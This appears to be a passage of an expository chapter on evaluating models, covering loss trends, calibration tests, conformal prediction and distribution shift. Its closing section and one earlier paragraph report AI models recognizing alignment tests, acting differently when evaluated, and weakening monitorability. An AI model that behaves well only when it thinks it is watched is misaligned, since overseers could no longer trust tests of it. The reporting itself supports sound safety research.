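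The exact factor is uncertain. 机器之心 reports that METR's range was roughly 4 to 10, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, did not speed up as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data, and that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for it. The tokenizer change came long before 2026, so it can't have caused the recent break.

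The philosopher Toby Ord raised another worry, that newer models have an advantage on a test made of code because they train on more of it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. For 19 models with public weights, he measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data were collected. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. OpenAI's models may differ from these.

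The most serious objection is that the steeper line may show OpenAI catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In gw's account, a model from around March 2026 then applied two years of research at once, and later models used computing power that had gone unused. The losses would then show a delayed step down, and their fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. The published losses fit it fairly well, since Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

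METR researchers have since suggested why loss broke its trend while capability scores did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but on most benchmarks a model can write out long reasoning before answering. A model could therefore improve a lot at single predictions without improving as much at using a long answer. METR describes its note on this hypothesis as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

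### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. These losses are far below OpenAI's, but only the shapes of the curves are comparable because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

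The difference in shape between the curves bears on the objection to METR's finding. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from then to November, even counting an unreleased model of the kind that METR left out. If AI were speeding up pretraining research everywhere by a factor of seven, Anthropic's curve should have bent more sharply. The comparison uses too few points to be conclusive, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's sevenfold change was specific to OpenAI.

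In the accompanying article, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- Loss misses what a model gains from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and actions.
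- Developers can make the loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. They could change how the step size shrinks at the end of pretraining, for instance, or train partly for a different objective.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe because flawed rewards can teach bad behaviour.

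Larsen and colleagues give the example of a developer gaming a limit with a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other. An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a milder version is harder to spot. Giving one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion would add about 20.7/1,000 = 0.021 to a model's average loss. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss took almost a year to fall by that much.

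The evidence for the claim about safety is weaker. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models scored better in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest (lower is better). But the strongest model was also the most aware of being tested, which may have improved its score. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

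### The same loss with different capability

There is a much stronger case that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The table combines the published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies' losses are in different units.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
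| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores well below o3, so a limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

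Ivanov estimated the size of this effect with an ordinary linear regression. For his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted the capability score from the base model's loss (adjusted for the tokenizer) and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace would have continued without any progress in loss. Loss and date together account for most of the variation among these models (R² = 0.90). However, the relationship might not stay linear if a limit on loss forced developers to put all their effort into later training, and Ivanov doubts that his result would carry over to that case.

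### Predicting task scores from scale

Within pretraining, the link between scale and task performance is more regular. The usual way to forecast a benchmark score has two stages, predicting the loss from the amount of training computation and then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that errors accumulate over the two stages and predict the score directly. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights, they use

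−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If a model's accuracy is 50% and α is 0.2, ten times as much computation divides −log Q by 1.58 and raises accuracy to 65%. Another factor of ten raises it to 76%.

They trained models with up to 17 billion weights in 130 experiments, fitted the formula to the smaller ones, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8k.

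Unlike the scaling law for loss, this formula has no constant for the noise floor, because most benchmark questions have a right answer and a perfect model could answer them all correctly. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, and for these Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a ceiling below 100%. Again, we can't determine that ceiling from the scores alone.

The predictions also hold only for a fixed training recipe, without later reinforcement learning. Computation is a poor guide when comparing models trained with different recipes. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, and considers loss a much better indicator of a model's ability than the computation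 used to train it.

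## Whether the predicted probabilities are right

A held-out loss depends on how good a model's probabilities are, but it also includes noise that no model could remove. People who act on a probability want to know whether outcomes predicted at 80% happen about 80% of the time. A hospital might have a doctor review only the scans on which a network's confidence is low, which works only if the network's confident answers are usually right.

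Accuracy, calibration and perfect fit are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is how often the outcome with the highest predicted probability occurs. A model has good *calibration* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outcomes given an 80% chance occur 80% of the time. A *perfect fit* is stricter, because it requires the predicted probability to equal the true one for every input.

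Suppose that, given the morning's air pressure, the chance of rain is 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, so it rains on 30% of days overall. The table compares three forecasters. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain.

| Forecast on the two kinds of day | Accuracy | Average calibration gap | Brier score |
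|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 99% and 1% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Calibration is necessary for a perfect fit but not sufficient. The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. The overconfident forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated but far more useful.

The Brier score is the mean squared residual from regression, computed between predicted probabilities and outcomes of 0 or 1. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so always predicting the base rate doesn't give a good score. Like cross-entropy, it has a noise floor, which is 0.09 here.

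### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the share that were right in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

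Take a model with 400 predictions at four levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Cases | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.10 |

With one bin per confidence level, the ECE is 0.10. If the lower two levels are merged into one bin and the upper two into another, average confidence is 0.65 in the first bin and 0.85 in the second. The fractions of correct predictions are the same, at 130/200 = 0.65 and 170/200 = 0.85, so the ECE falls to 0 even though every stated probability is still wrong by ten percentage points.

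Very narrow bins cause the opposite error and make the ECE too high. If each bin holds a single case, the share of correct predictions in a bin is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model with confidences close to 0.8 would then have a gap of about 0.2 in four bins out of five and about 0.8 in the fifth, for an ECE of about 0.32. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) show in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this upward bias is smaller for more accurate models. In one family of image networks, the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins.

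Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no estimator of the true calibration error is reliable without assumptions about the data, however many cases there are. As with the noise floor, the difficulty is a lack of repeats, since a model may never give exactly the same probability twice. Their alternative, rankECE, compares cases with similar probabilities instead. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies each residual by the next one, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the residuals are pure noise and the products average zero. If the model is systematically wrong in some range, neighbouring residuals there tend to have the same sign, which makes the average positive. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and is far below it only if the error changes erratically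 between nearby probabilities.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before this step. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without scaling, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with T = 2. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set.

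Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the method popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, after finding that the networks of the time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which multiplied the scores by a full matrix, raised it from 16.5% to 25.5%. With 100 classes, that correction has 10,100 parameters, and there were only 5,000 validation images to fit them to.

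Their explanation links overconfidence to interpolation. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. During one training run, test cross-entropy got worse while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, but measuring accuracy did not reveal it because only the probabilities got worse.

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that several newer designs, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the earlier networks. Guo and colleagues had suggested that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues still found that larger models within most families were slightly worse calibrated at a given task, but the differences between families mattered more. Pretraining one design on about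 300 times as many images had no consistent effect on its calibration, so they suspect that the architecture matters most.

They also compared a more accurate model with a better-calibrated one in a simulated task where a model could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless it declined more than about 70% of cases. Different penalties could change that result.

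### Language models

Language models can express confidence through the probabilities they assign to tokens or through statements such as "I'm 80% sure", and the two can differ. Researchers can often read the token probabilities, but users usually see only the text.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that the later training that turns them into assistants makes calibration worse, even when it improves accuracy. OpenAI documented this for GPT-4. A likely contributing cause is that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

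It is hard to tell whether the effect is as large in the newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

In some studies, assistant models that were asked to state their confidence gave figures that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. But the stated figures depend on how the question is phrased, and they can even be lower for right answers than for wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) cites a 2026 study of Arabic medical questions in which models' stated confidence was negatively correlated with being right.

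Mariya measured the token probabilities of two small models, each with about 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice medical questions. Qwen2.5 answered 56% of the English questions correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. It gave more than two thirds of its answers a probability above 99%, and about a third of those were wrong. A temperature of 8.7 lowered its ECE from 0.39 to 0.07. These are not frontier models, and the study ran them at reduced numerical precision, so the size of the calibration error may not carry over to other models.

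After temperature scaling, the other model, Jais, resembled the forecaster who always says 30%. It got 31% of the Arabic questions right, and scaling lowered its ECE from 0.31 to 0.04. But nearly all its confidences were then close to 30%, so they were of little use for deciding which answers to trust. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the gap between the model's top two choices was larger for the right answer only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure for Qwen2.5 in English was 73%, and answering only the fifth of questions with the largest gaps cut its error rate from 44% to 10%.

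### GRASP

Calibration tests group cases by predicted probability and compare the predictions with the outcomes in each group. Classical goodness-of-fit tests check whether the model is right for each input. *GRASP* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2023) presents a test of this second kind for any classifier with two outcomes. It needs only the classifier's predictions on labelled cases not used in training.

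Let η(x) be the true probability of the outcome at input x and p(x) the model's. The null hypothesis is

average distance between η(x) and p(x) ≤ τ

where the analyst chooses the tolerance τ. The distance can be the absolute difference, for example, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the latter, the hypothesis is that the model's cross-entropy lies within τ of the noise floor.

The basic procedure turns each yes-or-no outcome into a number that should be evenly spread if the model is right:

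1. For each test case, draw a random number w. If the outcome occurred, draw it evenly between 0 and p(x); if not, draw it between p(x) and 1.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and count the w's in each.
3. If τ = 0, test whether the counts are consistent with equal probabilities. Otherwise, find the interval probabilities that best match the counts while staying within τ of equal, and reject the model if even those match poorly.

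If the model gives 80% and the true probability is 80%, w falls below 0.8 80% of the time and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the true probability is 60%, only 60% of the w's fall below 0.8, and the other 40% land in the top fifth of the range. With a suitably cautious threshold, the test's false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay within the chosen limit at every sample size, for any classifier and any source of independent cases.

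The basic test has a serious weakness because it pools the w's from all inputs. For the forecaster who always says 30%, too many w's fall below 0.3 on the wet kind of day and too few on the dry kind, and the two errors cancel exactly. The same happens with any calibrated model, so the basic test can't detect when such a model's probabilities are wrong for particular kinds of input.

Javanmard and Mehrabi offer a version for τ = 0 that looks for such patterns. The analyst trains a second model to predict w from the inputs, then does the same with many sets of random numbers. If the real w's are easier to predict than nearly all of the random ones, the classifier is missing a pattern in the inputs. In the rain example, w averages 0.2 on the wet kind of day and 0.6 on the dry kind, so air pressure predicts it. This is much like plotting residuals against an input, except that a model looks for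 the pattern instead of the analyst.

They tried this version on simulated data with 300 inputs, where the true probabilities came from a known network. They trained two networks on the same 65,536 examples, one starting from ordinary random weights and the other from the true weights plus a little noise. On test sets of 128 cases, the two had very similar accuracy. At a 10% significance level, the test rejected the first network 49.2% of the time, the second 21.2%, and the true model 9.8%, which is about the intended false-alarm rate.

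So the test detects differences in fit that accuracy barely shows, but accuracy is a weak baseline because it ignores the probabilities. With enough test cases, comparing the two networks' cross-entropy would also show which is closer to the true probabilities, since the noise floor is the same for both. Unlike that comparison, GRASP can test a single network on its own.

### DeepGOF and the location of a misfit

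A rejection doesn't tell an analyst what to fix. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, present DeepGOF-1, a test for logistic regression that also produces a map of the errors. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and hospitals often use it to predict risks such as death. The test works as follows:

1. Choose the two inputs with the strongest linear effects, and divide the patients into sixths by each, which gives a 6 × 6 grid.
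2. In each cell, subtract the predicted number of deaths from the observed number and divide by the standard deviation expected from chance.
3. Score the grid with a small neural network, trained once on simulated misfits and then kept fixed.
4. Simulate 199 sets of outcomes from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and score those grids too. The p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the real one, counting the real one among the 200.

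The neural network supplies only the score. The simulations determine how large a score would be by chance, so the analyst doesn't have to rely on the network to determine significance. On one benchmark, adding up the squared cells worked about as well as the network. The network helped when the misfit involved two of the ten inputs.

Ebrahim and colleagues applied the test to records of 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients, of whom 2,328 died. The model, in which each input had a straight-line effect, looked well calibrated. In each sixth of patients, grouped by predicted risk, observed and predicted death rates agreed within three percentage points. DeepGOF-1 rejected the model with the smallest p-value it can give, 0.005. A map chosen by comparing every pair of inputs showed more deaths than predicted at very low and very high values of blood pressure, and of breathing rate. A straight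 line can't represent a risk that rises at both ends. The calibration check missed the excess deaths because patients with these extreme values were spread over ordinary levels of predicted risk, where their errors averaged out. Allowing a curve for blood pressure raised the predicted risk of death for an otherwise typical patient with very low pressure from 29% to 36%.

A second version tests fixed predictions on new patients. It needs no refitting and works for any model that outputs probabilities, including neural networks. In 20 random splits of the hospital data, the researchers fitted the straight-line model to one half and tested it on the other. DeepGOF-1 rejected the model in all 20, while the calibration belt, a standard test that compares outcomes with predicted risk, rejected it in only 2.

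The map is most useful when the inputs are few and meaningful, like blood pressure. A pixel seldom means anything by itself, so someone testing an image network would have to choose other variables, such as the hospital or the patient's age. The test also misses errors that cancel within each cell. Its usual rule for choosing the two inputs misses an input if risk is U-shaped across its range with no overall slope, although checking all pairs can find it.

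### When a model passes

If the test doesn't reject a model, that means only that it didn't detect a misfit larger than the tolerance with the data available. In the GRASP experiment, the worse network passed about half the time. Another of Javanmard and Mehrabi's simulations used a model whose probabilities were off by 0.73 on average. With 5,000 cases, the basic test always rejected the hypothesis that the average error was at most 0.44, but it rejected the hypothesis that the error was at most 0.48 only 18% of the time. A version that also used knowledge of how the inputs were distributed could reject maximum errors of up to 0.66. GRASP therefore gives a lower bound on the misfit, and that bound can be far below the actual misfit.

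More data make a test more sensitive, but passing it still doesn't prove that the model fits perfectly. For example, on the photographs labelled from a table of coin flips, a model that always predicts 50% could pass any valid test and still be wrong about every case. An analyst can establish only that predicted and observed frequencies agree, within a margin of error, for a large enough group chosen in advance. A pass is stronger evidence of a good fit if the test would probably have caught the kinds of error that matter to the user.

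Given a large enough sample, a test of perfect fit will reject almost any model, even one whose errors are too small to matter. Testing whether the error exceeds a set tolerance avoids this, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable for the model's intended use.

### Conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* doesn't try to find out whether the probabilities are right. It uses them to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Mariya applied it to the medical questions. With 99 labelled questions kept out of training, it works like this:

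1. For each of the 99 questions, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with m questions and a permitted error rate of α, take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose own score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15:

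| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | A |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | A, B, C, D |

The guarantee holds because a new question from the same source as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. Its score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. This doesn't depend on the model, so the guarantee holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. It fails if the new questions differ systematically from the old ones.

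But the 90% is an average over questions. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, the sets for the hard ones need to contain it only half the time, because 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. A doctor with a hard question would have an even chance of getting a set without the right answer, and the method doesn't identify which questions are hard. Sets with only one answer aren't guaranteed to be right 90% of the time either. A useful guarantee for each question would require knowing how likely the answers are for that exact input, which we can't learn from the data without further assumptions.

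In Mariya's experiments, the share of sets containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. The size of the sets varied much more. With a 90% target and after temperature scaling, the average set for Qwen2.5 in English contained 2.5 of the 4 options. For Jais in Arabic, the average set contained 89% of the options, and two thirds of the sets included every option. Randomly selecting 90% of the options would achieve the same coverage, so these sets gave a user almost no information about which answer was right.

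An evaluator can also run the procedure separately for each group, such as each medical speciality. The guarantee then holds on average within each speciality, but each one needs its own labelled questions. For 90% coverage, each needs at least nine. With only nine, the threshold is the largest score, so one badly answered question can make every prediction set for that speciality large.

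## When models with equal test scores behave differently in use

A model's score on held-out data indicates how well it will perform in use only if the cases it is used on resemble the test data. Suppose that in a large collection of photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network tells the animals apart by their shape, and another by the colour of the ground. Both give the same answer for every photograph, so their accuracy is the same, and testing them on another million photographs from the same source wouldn't reveal a difference. They differ only on cases the collection doesn't contain, such as a cow on a beach.

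*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it is used on, such as the arrival of beach photographs. *Shortcut learning* means that a model relies on something, like the colour of the ground, that predicts the outcome in the training data but isn't what the user cares about. *Underspecification* means that the training recipe could return many models with equally good held-out scores that behave differently elsewhere. Nothing in the photographs favours the network that uses shape, so chance details of training may decide which network the developer gets.

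A shortcut does no harm until a shift breaks it, and a shift does no harm to a model that ignores whatever changed.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Even simple models can be underspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) start with a standard epidemic model that has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection, D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also if β = 1.2 per day and D = 1 day. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but infections peak at 30% of the population in the first and 1.5% in the second.

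In their main experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. They then ran *stress tests*, which check a model on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. Some used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage. Another used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

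| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 runs would be about 11 percentage points apart. With 50,000 test images, sampling noise accounts for only about 0.2 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images didn't predict its accuracy on the damaged ones, since the correlations were indistinguishable from zero.

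However, pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 run's score by 56 points, and most of that loss was common to all the runs, so choosing the best seed would recover only a small part of it. Changing the seed is also a small change to training, and other models with the same test score could differ more.

The effect also appeared in systems closer to practical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with human ones at 0.87 to 0.90, but how strongly the models linked professions with gender, measured by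 correlation with US employment figures, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Sometimes a shortcut improves the test score, so the best-scoring model has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure, and retraining with another seed doesn't fix it. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on surgical ink. Doctors draw around lesions that worry them, and their judgement may depend on information missing from the photograph, so ink predicts cancer better than the image alone would. But a network meant to help with the diagnosis should work before a doctor has marked the skin.

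Julia Winkler and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 by comparing images of the same moles with and without ink. The network wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless moles without ink and 54% with it. Because only the ink changed, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of marked and unmarked patients.

Researchers have since found many such cases. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different hospitals, so anything that identified the hospital also predicted the diagnosis. The networks relied partly on text markers at the edge of the X-ray, and did much worse on images from other hospitals. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues showed that methods for removing demographic shortcuts can narrow accuracy gaps between patient groups at the original hospital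 but not at a new one, so a corrected model also needs testing under changed conditions.

### When accuracy carries over

Accuracy before and after a shift often moves together. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set described earlier, every model did worse, but the ranking hardly changed. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern across many models and several kinds of shift, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. The relationship was close to a straight line after a transformation of the accuracies:

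z(accuracy after) = a × z(accuracy before) + b

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy before the shift has 69% after it, and one with 98% has 94%. When this relationship holds, developers who improve accuracy before the shift can expect to improve it after the shift too.

This is compatible with the seed experiment. If runs lie on such a line, those whose ordinary accuracies differ by 0.1 points should differ by little more than that after a shift. But ResNet-50's accuracies on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ordinary accuracy can therefore separate weak models from strong ones and still be useless for choosing among models with nearly equal scores.

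The linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift also weakens or reverses in some cases. Miller and colleagues found much weaker relationships when they added certain kinds of noise to small photographs, and when tumour-detecting networks were tested on tissue scans from a new hospital. In 2022 Damien Teney and colleagues reported real data sets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. Shortcuts like surgical ink can cause this, because a model that relies more on the ink scores better on images with ink and worse on images without it. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because those studies covered a biased selection of models.

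### Estimating error without new labels

After release, a developer usually has plenty of new inputs, but few are labeled with the correct answer. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer can estimate the new error rate by reweighting the old test results. Suppose a network errs on 2% of images from one camera and 20% of images from another, and 90% of the test images come from the first. Its test error is 3.8%, but a clinic that takes half its images with each camera should expect 11%. This method works only if the test data contain every kind of case that occurs in use, and if each kind is as difficult as before.

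Another method uses the model's confidence. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed this version in 2022:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled held-out data. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.62.
3. Count how many of the new, unlabelled cases exceed 0.62. If 78% do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

Developers can also use disagreement between models to gauge their error. When two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Christina Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when models' accuracies before and after a shift in the data lie on a line, as they often do, the rates of agreement between pairs of networks lie on almost the same line. A developer can fit that line without new labels and use it to estimate accuracy after the shift, rather than only a lower limit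 on error.

The seed experiment allows a rough check of a simpler rule, that errors grow in proportion to disagreement. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Their error on the ordinary images was 24%, so the rule predicts an ObjectNet error of 77%, and the actual error was 74%. For BiT, the rule predicts 55%, and the actual error was 48%. These estimates are accurate enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not to choose between similar models.

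Both methods fail when the models share a shortcut. If two networks classify cows and camels by the colour of the ground, and the new photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass, the networks will agree on every photograph with their usual confidence. The estimated accuracy will stay high although the true accuracy is zero.

A better calculation can't solve this problem. The old labels fit equally well whether the label depends on the animal or on the ground. These networks are right about every new photograph if it depends on the ground, and wrong about every one if it depends on the animal. The old data and the unlabelled new photographs are the same in both cases, so any accuracy estimate based only on them is also the same, and must be badly wrong in at least one case. We know that "cow" refers to the animal, but not from the data. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that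 estimating accuracy after a shift is impossible without assumptions about how the relationship between inputs and labels can change.

### Testing for the changes that matter

Practitioners can make the test resemble the intended use more closely. If a model will be used at new hospitals, they can train it on all but one hospital, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each hospital. If it will predict next year's cases, they can train it on earlier years and test it on the latest. The precision of the performance estimate then depends on the number of hospitals or years. For example, ten thousand patients from five hospitals give only five results for performance at an unfamiliar hospital.

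Practitioners can also report accuracy separately for each group of test examples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test photographs show an animal on an unusual kind of ground. A network that uses only the ground to identify the animal gets those 100 wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy is 99%. A network that uses the animal's shape and misclassifies 1% of each group also has an accuracy of 99%. On the 100 unusual photographs, the first network's accuracy is 0% and the second's is 99%.

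The worst of many groups can look bad by chance. If there are 20 groups of 100 cases and the true accuracy is 90% in all of them, the lowest score will typically be around 84%. In a study of ten networks that classify skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues checked for chance effects by randomly shuffling the skin-type labels and measuring how much the networks' accuracies varied within arbitrary groups of the same size. The observed variation was larger than expected for one skin type (p = 0.03), but chance could explain it for the three others they report. Group scores also help only with groups that are recorded in the data.

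Altering an input can show what a model relies on. An analyst might change the background in a photo of a cow, or give a language model two sentences that differ only in whether a man or a woman is walking. If the prediction changes when it shouldn't, the analyst has found a fault in a specific case, which an average score could hide. With images, the editing itself may change the prediction, so it helps to compare the result with an edit of the same kind that leaves the suspected shortcut unchanged.

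Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed shows whether a stress-test result is typical of the training recipe or particular to one run. A developer who picks the run that does best on a stress test needs fresh stress-test data to estimate how good it is, because the winning score is likely to be too high, as it is when models are chosen on a test set. Repeating all of pretraining is usually too expensive for the largest language models, so it is more realistic to vary the seed only in later training.

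Practitioners keep testing a model after release by monitoring it in use. Changes in the inputs or in the model's average confidence give an early warning, but they can miss a failure in which the model remains confident. Labelling a random sample of real cases avoids this problem. With 200 cases a month, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to notice a serious decline.

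### Models that recognize tests

If a recent language model can distinguish tests from ordinary work, it can behave differently in the two, and more test questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. This matters most for tests of *alignment*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Many of these tests put the model in an invented situation with an opportunity to cheat or cause harm.

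In the METR research note *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening. In one pre-release test covered by the AISI report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated on 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

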